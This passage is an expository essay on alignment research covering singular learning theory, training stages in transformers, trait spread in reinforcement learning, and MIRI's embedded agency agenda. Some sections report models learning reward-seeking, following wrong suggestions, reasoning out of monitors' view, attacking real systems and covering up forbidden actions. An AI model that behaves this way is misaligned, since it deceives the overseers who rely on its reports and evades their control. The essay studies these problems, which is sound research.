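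The first term is the region's total loss over the examples. The second is a penalty for how precisely the settings must be chosen. With *n* examples, the learner can distinguish settings whose losses differ by about 1/*n*, so only a fraction of the region proportional to *n*<sup>−λ</sup> still fits well. The negative logarithm of that fraction is λ log *n*, plus a constant. The approximation leaves out smaller terms, including one for the region's initial probability.

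Suppose region A has a loss 0.01 higher than region B, but a learning coefficient of 10 instead of 50:

| Examples | Extra cost of A's errors (0.01*n*) | Extra cost of B's precision (40 log *n*) | Favored region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 276 | A |
| 10,000 | 100 | 368 | A |
| 40,000 | 400 | 424 | A |
| 45,000 | 450 | 429 | B |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 461 | B |

A and B have equal F at about 43,000 examples. The shift from A to B is abrupt, because the probability depends exponentially on F. At 40,000 examples A is about 23 billion times as probable as B, and at 45,000 B is about 2 billion times as probable as A. The starting probabilities make little difference here. If B's starting probability relative to A's were a million times higher, the shift would come only about 1,500 examples sooner.

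If we add a region C, with a loss 0.001 below B's and a learning coefficient of 90, the learner will stay in B until it has seen about 530,000 examples and then move to C. So the theory predicts learning in stages, with long periods in one region and quick moves to a more accurate and more complicated one. It also predicts that patterns which improve the average loss only slightly, perhaps because they are rare, will tend to be learned later.

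The formula also applies to which goal a system learns. If the cheese is always on the left in training, a network that goes left and a network that goes to the cheese have the same loss. The first term cancels, and more data only strengthens the preference for the smaller learning coefficient. If going left has a coefficient lower by 2, the odds in its favor after 10,000 examples are about 100 million to one. To make the learner favor the cheese, we would have to put it somewhere else in some of the examples. This is a quantitative version of the 2018 argument that a search will tend to find an easier substitute for the intended objective. The formula doesn't determine which of the two networks has the smaller coefficient, so that has to be measured.

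### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues looked for such stages in ordinary training. They estimated the learning coefficient at many points and treated each plateau in the resulting curve as the boundary between two stages. Then they checked whether anything else about the network changed in each stage.

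To estimate the coefficient, they started from the network's current parameters and let them wander at random, with one pull toward low loss and another back toward the starting point. The estimate is

*n*β × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start),

where β sets the strength of the pull toward low loss. If there is a lot of room around the solution, the walk easily finds other settings with low loss, and the estimate is small. For the one-parameter losses above, and without the pull back to the start, the average excess loss is 1/(2*n*β) for *w*² and 1/(4*n*β) for *w*⁴, which gives the correct values of 1/2 and 1/4.

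Their first network was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, the components that let a transformer use earlier tokens. The plateaus divided its training into five stages:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | It learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It began to use the position of tokens and learned common phrases of three or four tokens |
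| 6,500 to 8,500 | Two heads in the first layer began to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Two heads in the second layer completed an induction circuit |
| After 17,000 | Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change |

An induction circuit continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. If an unusual name has come up once and its first half appears again, the circuit finds the earlier occurrence and predicts the second half. The heads that would later form this circuit began passing information to each other in the second stage, before the circuit measurably affected the network's predictions.

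The second network had about 50,000 parameters. In each problem, it was given pairs of inputs and outputs related by a hidden linear rule, and had to predict the output for a new input. During the first 1,000 steps, it learned to predict close to zero every time, which is the best prediction that ignores the examples. By step 40,000, it had learned to work out the rule from the examples. After that, it kept improving on typical problems but got worse on unusually large inputs, while many of the weights in its final normalization layer went to zero. The researchers again could not identify a change in the fifth stage.

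They found significant changes in eight of the ten stages. Repeating the training from different random starting points gave similar divisions. In the second network, standard measures of the landscape's curvature didn't reveal the same clear boundaries. The evidence would be stronger if they had predicted the changes, since a search with many measures is likely to find some change in any long stretch of training. But earlier researchers had described the induction circuit, and the boundaries separate the steps in which it formed, which is a good sign.

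The curves also show the estimated coefficient falling while the first heads of the induction circuit formed in the language model, and again while the second network's normalization weights went to zero. The simple account doesn't predict these drops. In the example with regions A, B and C, the coefficient can only rise. Hoogland and colleagues point out that a network can also lower its free energy by becoming simpler without increasing its loss. They consider a full explanation of these stages an open problem.

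### How parts of a network respond to the data

A single learning coefficient for the whole network can show that something changed, but not where. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced a finer measure called a susceptibility, which describes how strongly one component of a network, such as an attention head, would respond if we slightly changed the mix of training data. The term comes from physics, where it can describe how strongly a material responds to a weak magnetic field.

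We can estimate the response from the parameters' natural fluctuations, without changing the data or retraining. Suppose a single parameter *w* has the loss *w*², and adding a small share *h* of new data changes the loss to *w*² − 2*hw*. The best value of *w* then moves from 0 to *h*, so the response is 1 for each unit of *h*. We can get the same number by leaving the data unchanged and letting *w* wander as before. The new data would lower the loss by 2*w* for each unit of *h*, and the covariance between *w* and 2*w* is 1/(*n*β). Multiplying this by *n*β gives 1.

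In a 3-million-parameter transformer, attention heads had clearly different susceptibilities, and these differences separated groups of heads whose functions researchers already knew. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model, and found 510 interpretable clusters of patterns in text. Some reflected general features of language, and others were specific to the dataset. About half of the clusters (50.8%) matched features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that works very differently, so those clusters are unlikely to be artifacts of one method. The rest might be structure that the autoencoder missed or patterns that don't matter much to the model.

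The clusters from Pythia-14M remained coherent when measured with susceptibilities from models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. This suggests that larger models respond to many of the same patterns. It doesn't show what a new search in a larger model would find, and the structures that matter most for safety may not exist in a model as small as Pythia-14M.

### From a Bayesian learner to a trained network

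Engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, not Bayesian learning. The algorithm repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A Bayesian learner weighs all regions at once, so it can switch from A to B however far apart they are, but gradient descent can reach B only if its small steps lead there. Gradient descent may also reuse examples many times, in which case the number of steps and the *n* in the formula measure different things. *Math for AI safety* acknowledges that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and doesn't apply directly to gradient descent.

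Hoogland and colleagues call the connection an analogy. They support it with a 2023 experiment by Zhongtian Chen and colleagues on small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Both Bayesian learning and gradient descent moved suddenly from one way of encoding the input to another, and the estimated learning coefficient jumped when they did. This makes the analogy reasonable, but two learners that move in jumps could still end up with different solutions, and we need to know which solution a system reached to know what goal it has learned.

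The estimates are another weak point. The learning coefficient is strictly defined only at a setting where no small move lowers the loss, but Hoogland and colleagues applied the formula throughout training, when the network is usually not at such a setting. They reply that the estimator recovered the coefficient of a nearby solution in earlier tests, and that it gave stable results as long as the random walk was pulled back to its starting point strongly enough. But the researchers choose the strength of that pull. They use the same kind of random walk to estimate susceptibilities, and *Structural Inference* names the quality of the walk as the method's main limitation.

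Even with perfect estimates, identifying a stage shows only that something changed during that period. Hoogland and colleagues knew what to look for in the language model because other researchers had already worked out how the induction circuit works. They also haven't established that changes in the learning coefficient cause changes in structure. The best response so far is *Patterning* (2026), which runs the method in reverse. It used susceptibilities to decide which training examples to weight more heavily to produce a chosen change in the network. The induction circuit in a small language model formed earlier or later depending on the direction of the reweighting.

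In a second experiment, researchers trained networks to check whether parentheses balance, a task that two different algorithms can solve. By choosing data according to the algorithms' learning coefficients, they could select which algorithm the network learned. This is close to what a theory of training should offer, a way to choose between two systems that both perform the task. But the task was artificial, and people already understood both algorithms. The reasoning also assumes that gradient descent finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would favor, so the success is some evidence for that assumption in small networks.

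### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

Language models usually go through reinforcement learning after they have learned to predict text. This makes answers that score well with the grader more likely, and traits that the grader never looks at can spread in the process. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to explain how natural selection changes a population:

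change in average trait = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ω Δ*s*].

Here *s* is the amount of the trait in an answer, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The first term is positive if answers with more of the trait become more likely. The second term accounts for changes in *s* for the same answer, which can happen if we measure the trait inside the network. It is zero for traits we can read off the answer itself.

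Suppose half of a model's answers are long, half are correct, and 60% of the correct answers are long. One training step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong answer by 0.8:

| Kind of answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 30% | 36% |
| Long and wrong | 20% | 16% |
| Short and correct | 20% | 24% |
| Short and wrong | 30% | 24% |

The share of long answers rises from 50% to 52%, even though the grader ignores length. This increase of 0.02 equals the covariance. If training continued in the same way until no wrong answers remained, 60% of the answers would be long.

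Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with half a billion parameters, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestions were right during training, then measured how much wrong suggestions affected the trained model's answers. If the training suggestions had been right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion. If they had been right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong suggestions had almost no effect.

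The likely reason is that with four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is better than a guess, but one that is right a quarter of the time is no better. A model that was bad at arithmetic could therefore earn reward by following suggestions. Length in the example above was somewhat different, because it only accompanied correct answers.

The equation's estimates of the total change were within 0.033 of the measured values. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model as it learned to solve word problems. They kept the layers that produced these features fixed, which made the second term zero. The estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

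This accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the equation is true by definition for any change in probabilities. The experiments show that we can estimate the equation's terms from a sample of answers, but not that we can predict how a trait will change, since calculating ω requires the network from after the training step. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a form of accounting and say that forecasts would need further assumptions.

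Researchers are trying to find such assumptions for reward-seeking, which means working to please the grader. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when reward-seeking will win out over habits that earn high reward without aiming for it. Suppose training consists of 10,000 steps spread over 10 kinds of task. A habit that works on only one kind can earn reward in about 1,000 of those steps. If the steps are spread over 1,000 kinds of task, it can earn reward in only about 10. Reward-seeking can earn reward in all 10,000 steps in both cases.

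In the toy model, more varied training can therefore make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at first. The boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where it doesn't is close to a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in reward-seeking's starting probability requires multiplying the variety of the training by about the same factor.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general framework by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It is meant to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common, so that developers can remove the cause of a bad trait instead of suppressing its symptoms. It too predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as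 seeking reward.

The prediction is worrying because developers have good reasons to vary their training, including to stop models from learning narrow tricks. But sincerely trying to do what the user wants can also work across many tasks, so reward-seeking isn't inevitable. Measurements of real models are mixed so far. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking increased during one training run of OpenAI's o3, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect. To test whether variety explains the difference, researchers would have to compare training runs that differ in almost nothing else.

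### Anthropic's change of priorities

Both lines of research would be easier to check if we could fully explain how a trained network works. For years that was the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, which planned to break networks into understandable components and describe how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

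One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Another is that reading what models write may become a less reliable way to catch problems, because they increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The team also has urgent cases to investigate in which it matters what the model was "thinking", including models that attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Tools that translate a network's internal activity into text have been more successful than the search for complete explanations. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

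Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Singular learning theory doesn't require a complete explanation of a network to predict when its structure will change, so neither decision is evidence against it. But the decisions make it less likely that researchers will soon be able to match each stage in a large model's training to a mechanism, as they could with the induction circuit. Lindsey's list of current needs still includes anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment, and a monitor that reads a finished model's thoughts can't do that alone.

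## Competing explanations of the omissions

At least four reasons could explain why the 2018 list lacks a clear place for the five later questions. The questions may only expand on problems already listed. The list may be written from the viewpoint of an agent working out how to think, while later researchers took the viewpoint of someone studying an unfamiliar system. It may assume a single agent. Or its contents may come from an older research agenda. All four could be partly true, so it matters which gaps each one explains.

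### Embedded agency as a problem of abstraction

Wentworth makes the best case that nothing essential was missing. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), he argues that the problems of embedded agents mostly reduce to the single problem of throwing away information about a system while still being able to predict some aspects of it. For example, a street map of New York leaves out potholes and water mains, but it still shows how far Times Square is from the Met.

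An embedded agent's model has to be smaller than the world, so it has to leave something out. Wentworth therefore wants to know which questions a given map can answer, how small a map can be and still answer certain questions, and how to combine maps, as when a construction crew needs both a street map and a map of the water mains. He thinks the answers would directly address much of the world-models part of the list, including multi-level models and ontological crises.

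Maps that change what they describe are harder to understand than ordinary maps. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two routes, and each route takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 drivers on it. If a traffic app sends everyone down the first route, that route takes 20 minutes and the other takes 10, so the advice was wrong. If the app picks a route at random for each driver, both take about 15 minutes and nobody gets bad advice. Wentworth sees a natural role for randomness in these maps, but we first need to know what makes one better than another. He expects a theory of ordinary maps to answer that, so he would start with abstraction.

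He treats the other subproblems as further demands on the same theory:

| Subproblem | What a theory of abstraction would have to cover |
|---|---|
| Decision theory | Maps that represent causes, so that an agent can find its own choices on the map and ask what would happen if it chose differently |
| Robust delegation | Maps of the map-making process itself, so that an agent can improve the process and carry its goals over to the new map |
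| Subsystem alignment | A method that a computer could use to recognize other map-makers in the world |

Wentworth concedes that some problems of self-improvement aren't about abstraction, such as how an agent could change its decision theory or rewrite its code to run faster. He also leaves the treatment of copies for later.

The last row of the table goes beyond the 2018 list. The list includes the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against it. Wentworth adds that we need a way to find agents in the world, because we eventually want to point a machine at a human and have it work out what that human values. His argument shows that some later questions follow naturally from the list, but he had to supply this requirement himself. His rereading works best for concepts, where it led toward natural latents. It is much less useful for questions about what training builds or what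 happens when agents with different aims meet.

### A box in a circuit or a flow through a fluid

Demski replied in the comments that he doubted a theory of ordinary maps would extend so easily, because self-reference might change what kind of thing a belief is. We may be uncertain about a coin because we lack information, or about a road because its builders will react to our prediction. Demski suspected that these two kinds of randomness are fundamentally different.

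Wentworth was more confident that probability would cover both, and offered a puzzle about forgetting. Suppose we roll a 3 and a 5, and want to forget the sum but remember as much else as possible. One reader suggested picking a random pair for each of the 11 possible sums, then replacing the pair for 8 with the real one. Wentworth added that we should remember each pair with its sum's original probability, so that 8 still has a probability of 5/36. We then know nothing new about the sum, but if someone later tells us it was 8, we can recover the exact roll. Forgetting well therefore requires randomness even when nothing reacts to our beliefs. This suggests that the two kinds are related, but it doesn't show that one theory covers both.

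Wentworth and Demski also pictured agents differently. Wentworth imagined the universe as a giant circuit and drew a box around one finite piece of it, which takes in information, calculates and outputs a decision. Demski proposed imagining an agent "more as a flow through a fluid". An agent with limited computing power may not yet have learned how to handle its present situation, so we can't expect any single decision to be right, only that the agent will improve over time. A theory of rational agents should describe how it improves.

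Wentworth answered that people knew cats pursue goals, and roughly what cats want, long before anyone knew about evolution. He would first work out what makes a single decision effective and then ask what processes produce systems that decide that way. Demski agreed that this could be easier, but pointed out that cats don't get everything right on the first try. He also thought researchers had already found most of the easy results from the static picture.

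Demski, who co-wrote the list, came close to the later question about training when he suggested that agents are unlikely to exist without a learning process that produced them. Even then, he was asking how a rational agent should improve its reasoning, not which of several equally good networks gradient descent will find.

Another commenter asked where Wentworth's box should go. The commenter identified less with his startle reflex than with his bedroom, which he had arranged to encourage reading and fresh air, and he doubted that the question had a correct answer. Wentworth allowed some freedom on the input side, where the agent might begin at the eye or the optic nerve. He proposed a sharper rule for the output side, where an agent includes whatever it assumes it controls when it plans. This can include a car while someone is driving it. An agent can apply this rule to itself, but an observer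 would first have to find out how the agent plans.

### The agent's view and the observer's view

The difference between these two positions explains a lot about the 2018 text. MIRI's remark that carving out an agent is "most of the work" comes from a discussion of why correct choices look easy from outside. We have set up the problem as a function of the agent, so we can try different agents in it and see that an agent should take the $10. The agent can't do this because it can't observe how the outcome depends on its choice.

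The text stays with the agent's problem, but someone who wants to find an agent in a trained network has to do the carving.

The focus on the agent was partly deliberate. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring defined an embedded agent's intelligence by imagining a vastly intelligent designer who considers reality from outside and selects an agent to place in it. MIRI objects that embedded agents can't step outside the universe to think about how to think, and a theory built on that premise will naturally have little to offer someone who does have an outside view.

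The text does include some observers, though. The agent that has to trust a successor and the tester of programs that should only print 1 face much the same problem as someone evaluating a trained model, but the text gives them few tools.

Garrabrant later tried to connect the two views. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* presents a frame as a first-person perspective added to a third-person set of possible worlds. In episode 9 of the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that we want to be able to look at a system and figure out what it is optimizing for, but that in general we can't.

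Garrabrant's example was Evan Hubinger's work on myopia, which means building a system that doesn't look far ahead. The host, Daniel Filan, suggested requiring the system to care only about the next 10 seconds of physical time. Garrabrant replied that we would still have to tell, by looking at the system, whether it was optimizing for those 10 seconds. When he tried to make such practical questions precise, he kept running into the problems of embedded agency, including counterfactuals and the agent's boundary.

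He also described his work on concepts as a side effect. He had been studying time, decision theory and agents that model each other when he noticed that finite factored sets might help distinguish good concepts from bad ones. For example, suppose a digit is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, and its color is independent of its value. We could define "grue" as the property of being a green 0 or a blue 1, but treating it as basic would be a mistake because it combines color and value.

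Garrabrant suggested that we may be wrong to treat the individual neurons in a neural network as basic, because they may be mixtures of more basic properties, as grue is. Filan objected that finding good concepts is different from finding the concepts a system uses. This matters for safety because a network could use grue even if color would serve it better.

By episode 15 of AXRP (2022), Wentworth had a research plan for understanding agency through natural abstractions. The topics included how *E. coli* find sugar and how to infer agency in real-world systems, which are both questions for an observer.

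This explanation covers more of the gaps than the other three. Whether a trained system has goals and what training builds are both questions an outside observer would ask. So is where an agent's boundary lies, once we look for an agent instead of assuming one. The explanation is less helpful for groups of agents, since the text already discusses them from the inside.

### One unified agent

MIRI's text describes subsystem alignment as the problem of being "one unified agent" whose parts don't fight it or each other. It gives a similar reason for valuing Bayesian updating, which keeps an agent's actions on Monday from working against its actions on Tuesday. If unity is the aim, a part with its own goals looks mainly like a threat. This helps explain why the text omits the question behind later work on hierarchical agency, which is when a collection of agents becomes an agent.

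But "Embedded Agency" also undermines the idea of a single agent. It argues that an agent's future self is another part of its environment, which makes robust delegation a problem between agents even if only one person is involved.

There is also a principled reason why the list has no separate heading for other agents. Game theory divides the world into agents and everything else, and treats agents specially. MIRI considers this almost as bad as placing the agent outside the world. A theory of embedded agents should let each agent reason about the others as it reasons about anything else, and reflective oracles were attractive because they allow this.

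That is a good reason to leave out the heading, but not the subject. The five polluting countries discussed earlier would reach the same bad result even if each predicted the others perfectly, because better models of other agents don't remove conflicts between the agents' aims. The assumption of a single agent also doesn't explain the gaps about concepts and training, which arise for one agent as much as for many.

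### An older agenda, presented as a puzzle

MIRI describes the list as largely a refactoring of a technical agenda by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Soares and Fallenstein had described various things it would be useful to understand about aligning AI. The 2018 version presents much the same problems as parts of one central mystery about how the universe works. Some of the material was at least three years old, since the text cites 2015 papers on logical uncertainty, corrigibility (getting a system to accept correction) and trust in smarter successors.

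The new presentation also changed the stated purpose. MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, the conclusion of the series, treats the problems as an intellectual puzzle rather than an instrumental strategy. The worry is that our basic concepts of agency are wrong, since they work badly for agents that are part of the world, and that developers may still rely on them when building powerful systems. *Embedded Curiosities* doesn't predict, for example, that a real system will cause harm by being "too Bayesian". Safety remains the ultimate motive, but the series doesn't argue that AI safety requires these particular insights.

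In a comment on the opening post by Demski and Garrabrant, a reader asked what share of the alignment problem embedded agency represents and what the other major parts are. Garrabrant compared his group's work to science and most other alignment research to engineering. He said most other researchers make a plan for safe AI, look for flaws and try to fix them, while his group tries to build up understanding until the problem looks easier.

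He illustrated this with Hubinger's story about a puzzle in which a fixed number of simple robots must find their way through any maze. Hubinger proposed solutions and looked for counterexamples, while Garrabrant proved whatever he could about the robots until he had proved he had a solution. Garrabrant said he was trying to figure out the other major parts of the alignment problem.

The list was not meant to cover all of AI safety, so not every missing safety question is an oversight. Some readers still took it as complete. One reviewer called the series "a list of everything which needs to be figured out" to understand agents as well as we understand refrigerators.

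The list's origin explains many of its items, but it does little to justify omitting the boundary problem, because dividing the world into agent and environment is part of embedded agency under any interpretation of the term.

The 2020 revision didn't fill the gap either. According to *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"* (2020), Demski liked that the revision explains the old ideas more thoroughly, but the four subproblems stayed the same.

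### AIXI as part of its own world

Researchers are still working on the problems on the list. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examined a common belief that AIXI fails if we make it treat its own actions as part of the world. They found that nobody had analyzed the most direct version of this change in detail.

Ordinary AIXI judges a hypothesis by how well it predicts observations and rewards, given the actions. "Joint AIXI" also judges it by how well it predicts the actions. This can change its beliefs about the environment. Suppose an agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and receives the same number back as its reward. It compares two hypotheses that start with equal odds:

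- **A:** The actions are random, and the reward always equals the action.
- **B:** The actions alternate between 0 and 1, and the reward equals the action 60% of the time.

If the actions alternate for 10 steps, ordinary AIXI favors A by about 165 to 1, because only A predicts the rewards correctly. Joint AIXI favors B by about 6 to 1, because B's success in predicting the actions outweighs its errors about the rewards. Joint AIXI would recover here if every program were available, since some program predicts both correctly.

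Wyeth and Hutter proved that recovery isn't guaranteed. Even in this trivial environment, there is a sequence of actions for which joint AIXI never settles on the right prediction. No program can generate that sequence, so no hypothesis can predict it perfectly.

They also found a partial remedy, which is to rescale Joint AIXI's probabilities in the standard way. These add up to less than 100% because some programs stop producing output. After rescaling, Joint AIXI eventually learns to predict any computable environment that has no randomness, whatever actions it takes. Whether this extends to environments with randomness is an open problem.

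The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions, but joint AIXI picks its own and may never choose a sequence that confuses it. The common belief that the agent fails therefore remains unproved. Wyeth and Hutter think a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle avoids the difficulty, since it can consider hypotheses that describe its own behavior correctly.

They compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, much as the 2018 text does, but they cite MIRI's earlier technical papers rather than that text. Their work is therefore evidence that researchers still study the problems, but not that they still use the list to organize them. They also keep the agent's point of view, because they study what an agent should believe about a world that includes its own actions.

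### What later researchers mostly left behind

The 2018 list also contains problems that later programs mostly avoid. One is logical counterfactuals, or what would happen if an agent took an action that it can prove it won't take. Ordinary conditional probability gives no answer, because if the agent is certain that it won't take a $10 bill, the probability of any result given that it does is zero divided by zero.

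An observer can often avoid reasoning from something impossible. Kenton and colleagues move the cheese and see what the mouse does. A Cartesian frame specifies the result of every option from the start. Meulemans and colleagues require their agents to give every action a nonzero probability. These choices are sensible for their purposes, but they may not be available to an agent that knows its own code.

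Another problem is Vingean reflection, or trusting an agent smarter than oneself without being able to predict what it will do. We face a mild form of it when we plan a drive through a new city, because we choose the route in advance and trust our future selves to handle the details.

MIRI describes two ways an agent's trust in its successor or future self can go wrong. The first is the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent wants to approve a successor that acts on whatever their shared proof system proves. The obvious justification is that everything the system proves is true, but by Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about itself can prove every sentence, including false ones. The second is the procrastination paradox. An agent that trusts its future self without good reason can put off a task every day, always confident that it will do the task later. The solutions known in 2018 covered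 only limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for a good enough result.

Vingean reflection involves trusting a system whose actions you can't predict, and later researchers need something like it when they evaluate powerful systems. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness requires knowing what other policies would achieve, and Everitt and colleagues had to estimate how tall a tower a model could build if it used its abilities fully. Both are feasible with small grids and a few blocks, but an evaluator may have no idea what the best use of a much smarter system's abilities would look like. Even DUPOC, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will, doesn't solve this problem, because its trust depends on predicting the other program's action.
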